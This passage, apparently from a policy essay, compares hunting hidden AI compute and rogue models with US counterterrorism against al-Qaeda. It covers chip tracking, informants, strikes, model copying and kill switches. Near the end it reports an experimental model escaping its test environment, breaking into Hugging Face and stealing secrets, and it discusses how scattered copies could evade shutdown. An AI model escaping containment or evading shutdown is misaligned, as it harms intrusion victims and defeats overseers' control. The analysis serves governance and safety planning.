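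These figures assume that inspectors never overlook chips at a site they visit. They also concern training, which needs many sets, whereas an AI that only had to keep running might need just one. By the same formula, inspectors would have to make about 112,000 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that one set, nearly four times as many as the safety agency makes.

Inspectors could also use chip records to search for hidden compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on spotting secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips could also report their own locations, but they would first need better protection against tampering.

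Existing records of AI chips are incomplete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining chips to an owner and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, or more than 60,000 sets of 16. Still, these records are far better than anything the United States had on the men who passed through al-Qaeda's camps, whose number it could only estimate at 10,000 to 20,000.

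Informants led the CIA to many militants, and they could also help find hidden compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, including customs data, financial records, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work as three of six largely independent layers of verification. These three need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions may not hold for small numbers of chips.

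Parshall estimates that a 16-chip set needs a technician about once a year, so a network of 130 sets would occupy at least one or two technicians full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. A single small set might need no more helpers than bin Laden, who relied on two brothers, which makes it a much harder target for informants than a 130-set training network or a terrorist camp.

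Hiding a large cluster at sea would probably be harder than hiding it on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 chips on the seabed, and finds that power and cooling are feasible but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians cannot easily repair equipment inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

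Building such a site would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could build one, and that observers would be most likely to notice it during construction or maintenance. Satellites would probably not detect its heat once it was running.

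### Destroying the target

The missiles of August 1998 destroyed a camp near Khost, but al-Qaeda lost little because the camp was cheap. By contrast, Google's computing site in Omaha, Nebraska, cost an estimated $9 billion and has computing power equal to about 199,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Iran's attacks on Amazon in the Gulf showed that a few drones can put large data centres out of service. A successful strike on a large cluster could therefore do far more lasting damage than a strike on a camp.

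But an attacker would be less certain who was using a hidden data centre. Everyone at the Khost camp was there for military training, even if some were not al-Qaeda's men. A data centre can serve many unrelated customers, and outsiders may not know who they are. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user of the Omaha site.

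Civilians far away could also die if an attack cut off medical or emergency services. Such deaths would be harder to predict, and to count afterwards, than deaths near a camp.

A small set of chips is easy to destroy once found, but the model survives if there is another copy. MIRI's draft would let people keep unregistered chips with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and any model that fits in that memory also fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Police could seize the machines instead of bombing them, and might then find records of where other copies had gone. In the same way, the Abbottabad raid yielded papers and files as well as bin Laden.

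### The host's response

The Taliban's refusal to hand over al-Qaeda led to an invasion, while Pakistan's secret consent made years of drone strikes possible. Hidden compute is easiest to deal with when the host government is willing and able to help. If a dangerous AI were running on rented servers in a friendly country, for example, the government could order the company that owns them to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips from one point. A camp had no such switch, so even a cooperative host had to send soldiers or police.

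A rogue AI on stolen servers would also lack the protection that the Taliban gave al-Qaeda, since the servers' owner would presumably want it gone. But other governments would need to know what they were dealing with. Smith and colleagues report that correctly attributing the attack was a key need for shaping the international response in the RAND exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Mullah Omar asked for evidence against bin Laden before deciding what to do with him. A government asked to shut down a valuable data centre would have even more reason to demand proof, because the accusation might come from a commercial or military rival.

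A hostile host would hinder the search for small sets of chips more than the search for large clusters. Other countries can use satellites to look for a large cluster without the host's permission, but they need the utility's cooperation to monitor a power grid and the host's permission to send inspectors. Parshall's results apply to a country whose measurements the inspectors can trust. The United States had a similar difficulty in Pakistan, where it depended on local intelligence.

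The states most likely to build large clusters in secret are also much stronger than the Taliban were, since such a cluster requires billions of dollars, a reliable power supply and scarce chips. Some of them have nuclear weapons. The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons, but those strikes targeted militants rather than the state's own facilities. Bombing a government's AI project would be an attack on that government. This is a strong reason to expect that force would be harder to use against such a cluster than it was against al-Qaeda's camps.

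Deterring a government from building one could be difficult as well. In the model Parshall uses, a rational violator goes ahead only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A government that valued success nine times as much as it feared the penalty would take the risk if its chance of being caught was below 90 per cent. If it believed that advanced AI would give it lasting dominance over its rivals, or that a rival was about to gain such dominance, even a severe penalty might not deter it.

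### Regrowth

Al-Qaeda replaced its Khost camp within months, but the largest data centres would take longer to replace. Sites that use a gigawatt or more take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), citing Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 12 months for xAI's Colossus 2. A smaller cluster might be quicker to rebuild, especially if its chips survived the attack.

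Replacement chips would be harder to obtain than al-Qaeda's new recruits were. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if they had to. Al-Qaeda's volunteers came from many countries, and no government could stop the supply at its source.

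The owner might not need to replace every chip, because better methods keep reducing the computing power required. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, about 11,000 chips could match a cluster of 100,000 after two years. Parshall assumes a slower fall of one-third a year under an agreement like MIRI's, so the owner would still need about 44,000. Destroying a cluster would therefore set the owner back for longer if research were slowed.

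A developer can also lose hardware without losing the model. Developers save copies of the model during training so they can resume after a fault, which is how Meta could finish training Llama 3 despite hundreds of interruptions. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon's customers moved work to servers in other regions. A developer could do the same if it had other chips and a copy of the model elsewhere. Distributed training would make recovery easier still, because destroying one of 131 equal sites would remove less than 1 per cent of the computing power and leave 130 copies of the model.

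A trained model spreads much faster than a terrorist group can recruit. MIRI's draft limits the network connection of an unregistered set to 25 gigabits per second. Even at that speed, copying a model of 1,280 gigabytes would take

1,280 × 8 ÷ 25 ≈ 410 seconds, or about seven minutes

Al-Qaeda could not duplicate an experienced commander or bomb-maker, whereas an AI model can be copied. Each running copy needs chips, so a shortage of chips would limit how many copies could run at once, but it would do much less to prevent a few from surviving.

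Open-weight models can't be recalled, because their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Bombing the cluster that trained one would leave all the downloaded copies intact. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Destroying one company's cluster might also delay comparable systems by only a few months, unless governments restricted the developers just behind it too. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, which may be further ahead.

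### Keeping it gone

The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the benefits of its drone strikes in the tribal areas seem to have lasted only while the strikes continued. Preventing large clusters from being rebuilt might not require an occupation. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. After that, they could concentrate on a few factories and the declared data centres. This is the clearest way in which large clusters are easier to target than terrorist camps, though the advantage comes from controlling the supply of chips rather than from force.

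The advantage would shrink as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden chips to fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does. Secret chip factories are not feasible today but could become feasible if less advanced chips were enough. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The controls would have to last for years in both countries, and either government could change its mind, as the Taliban could about restraining al-Qaeda.

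A government trying to delete every copy of a model running on small sets of chips could search for years without learning whether it had already succeeded. Bin Laden was one man, and the soldiers who killed him could identify his body. Deleting one copy of a model doesn't show how many remain, and a stored copy that nobody is running uses no electricity that could help searchers find it.

In 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models, according to the commentary *Kill switch*, which quotes the BBC. The model stole secrets, and Hugging Face said the intruder had acted with little or no human guidance. The commentary does not describe a copy of the model running on Hugging Face's chips. If the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could still have stopped it by switching them off. The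 incident is therefore evidence that an AI can break into other people's computers, but not that one has established itself there and survived a shutdown.

Companies are building emergency shut-offs, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (*AI models are escaping their cages*, office of Rep. Ted Lieu). A shut-off controlled by the operator would be most useful while the AI was still on the operator's own chips. It might not stop a copy running elsewhere if the new host had removed the shut-off.

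Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A rogue AI confined to one large cluster would probably belong in the first category, since someone could eventually cut the power. Copies scattered across unknown machines might be impossible to eliminate. For such incidents, Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. That would mean protecting power grids, banks and hospitals before anyone knew whether such an AI would appear.
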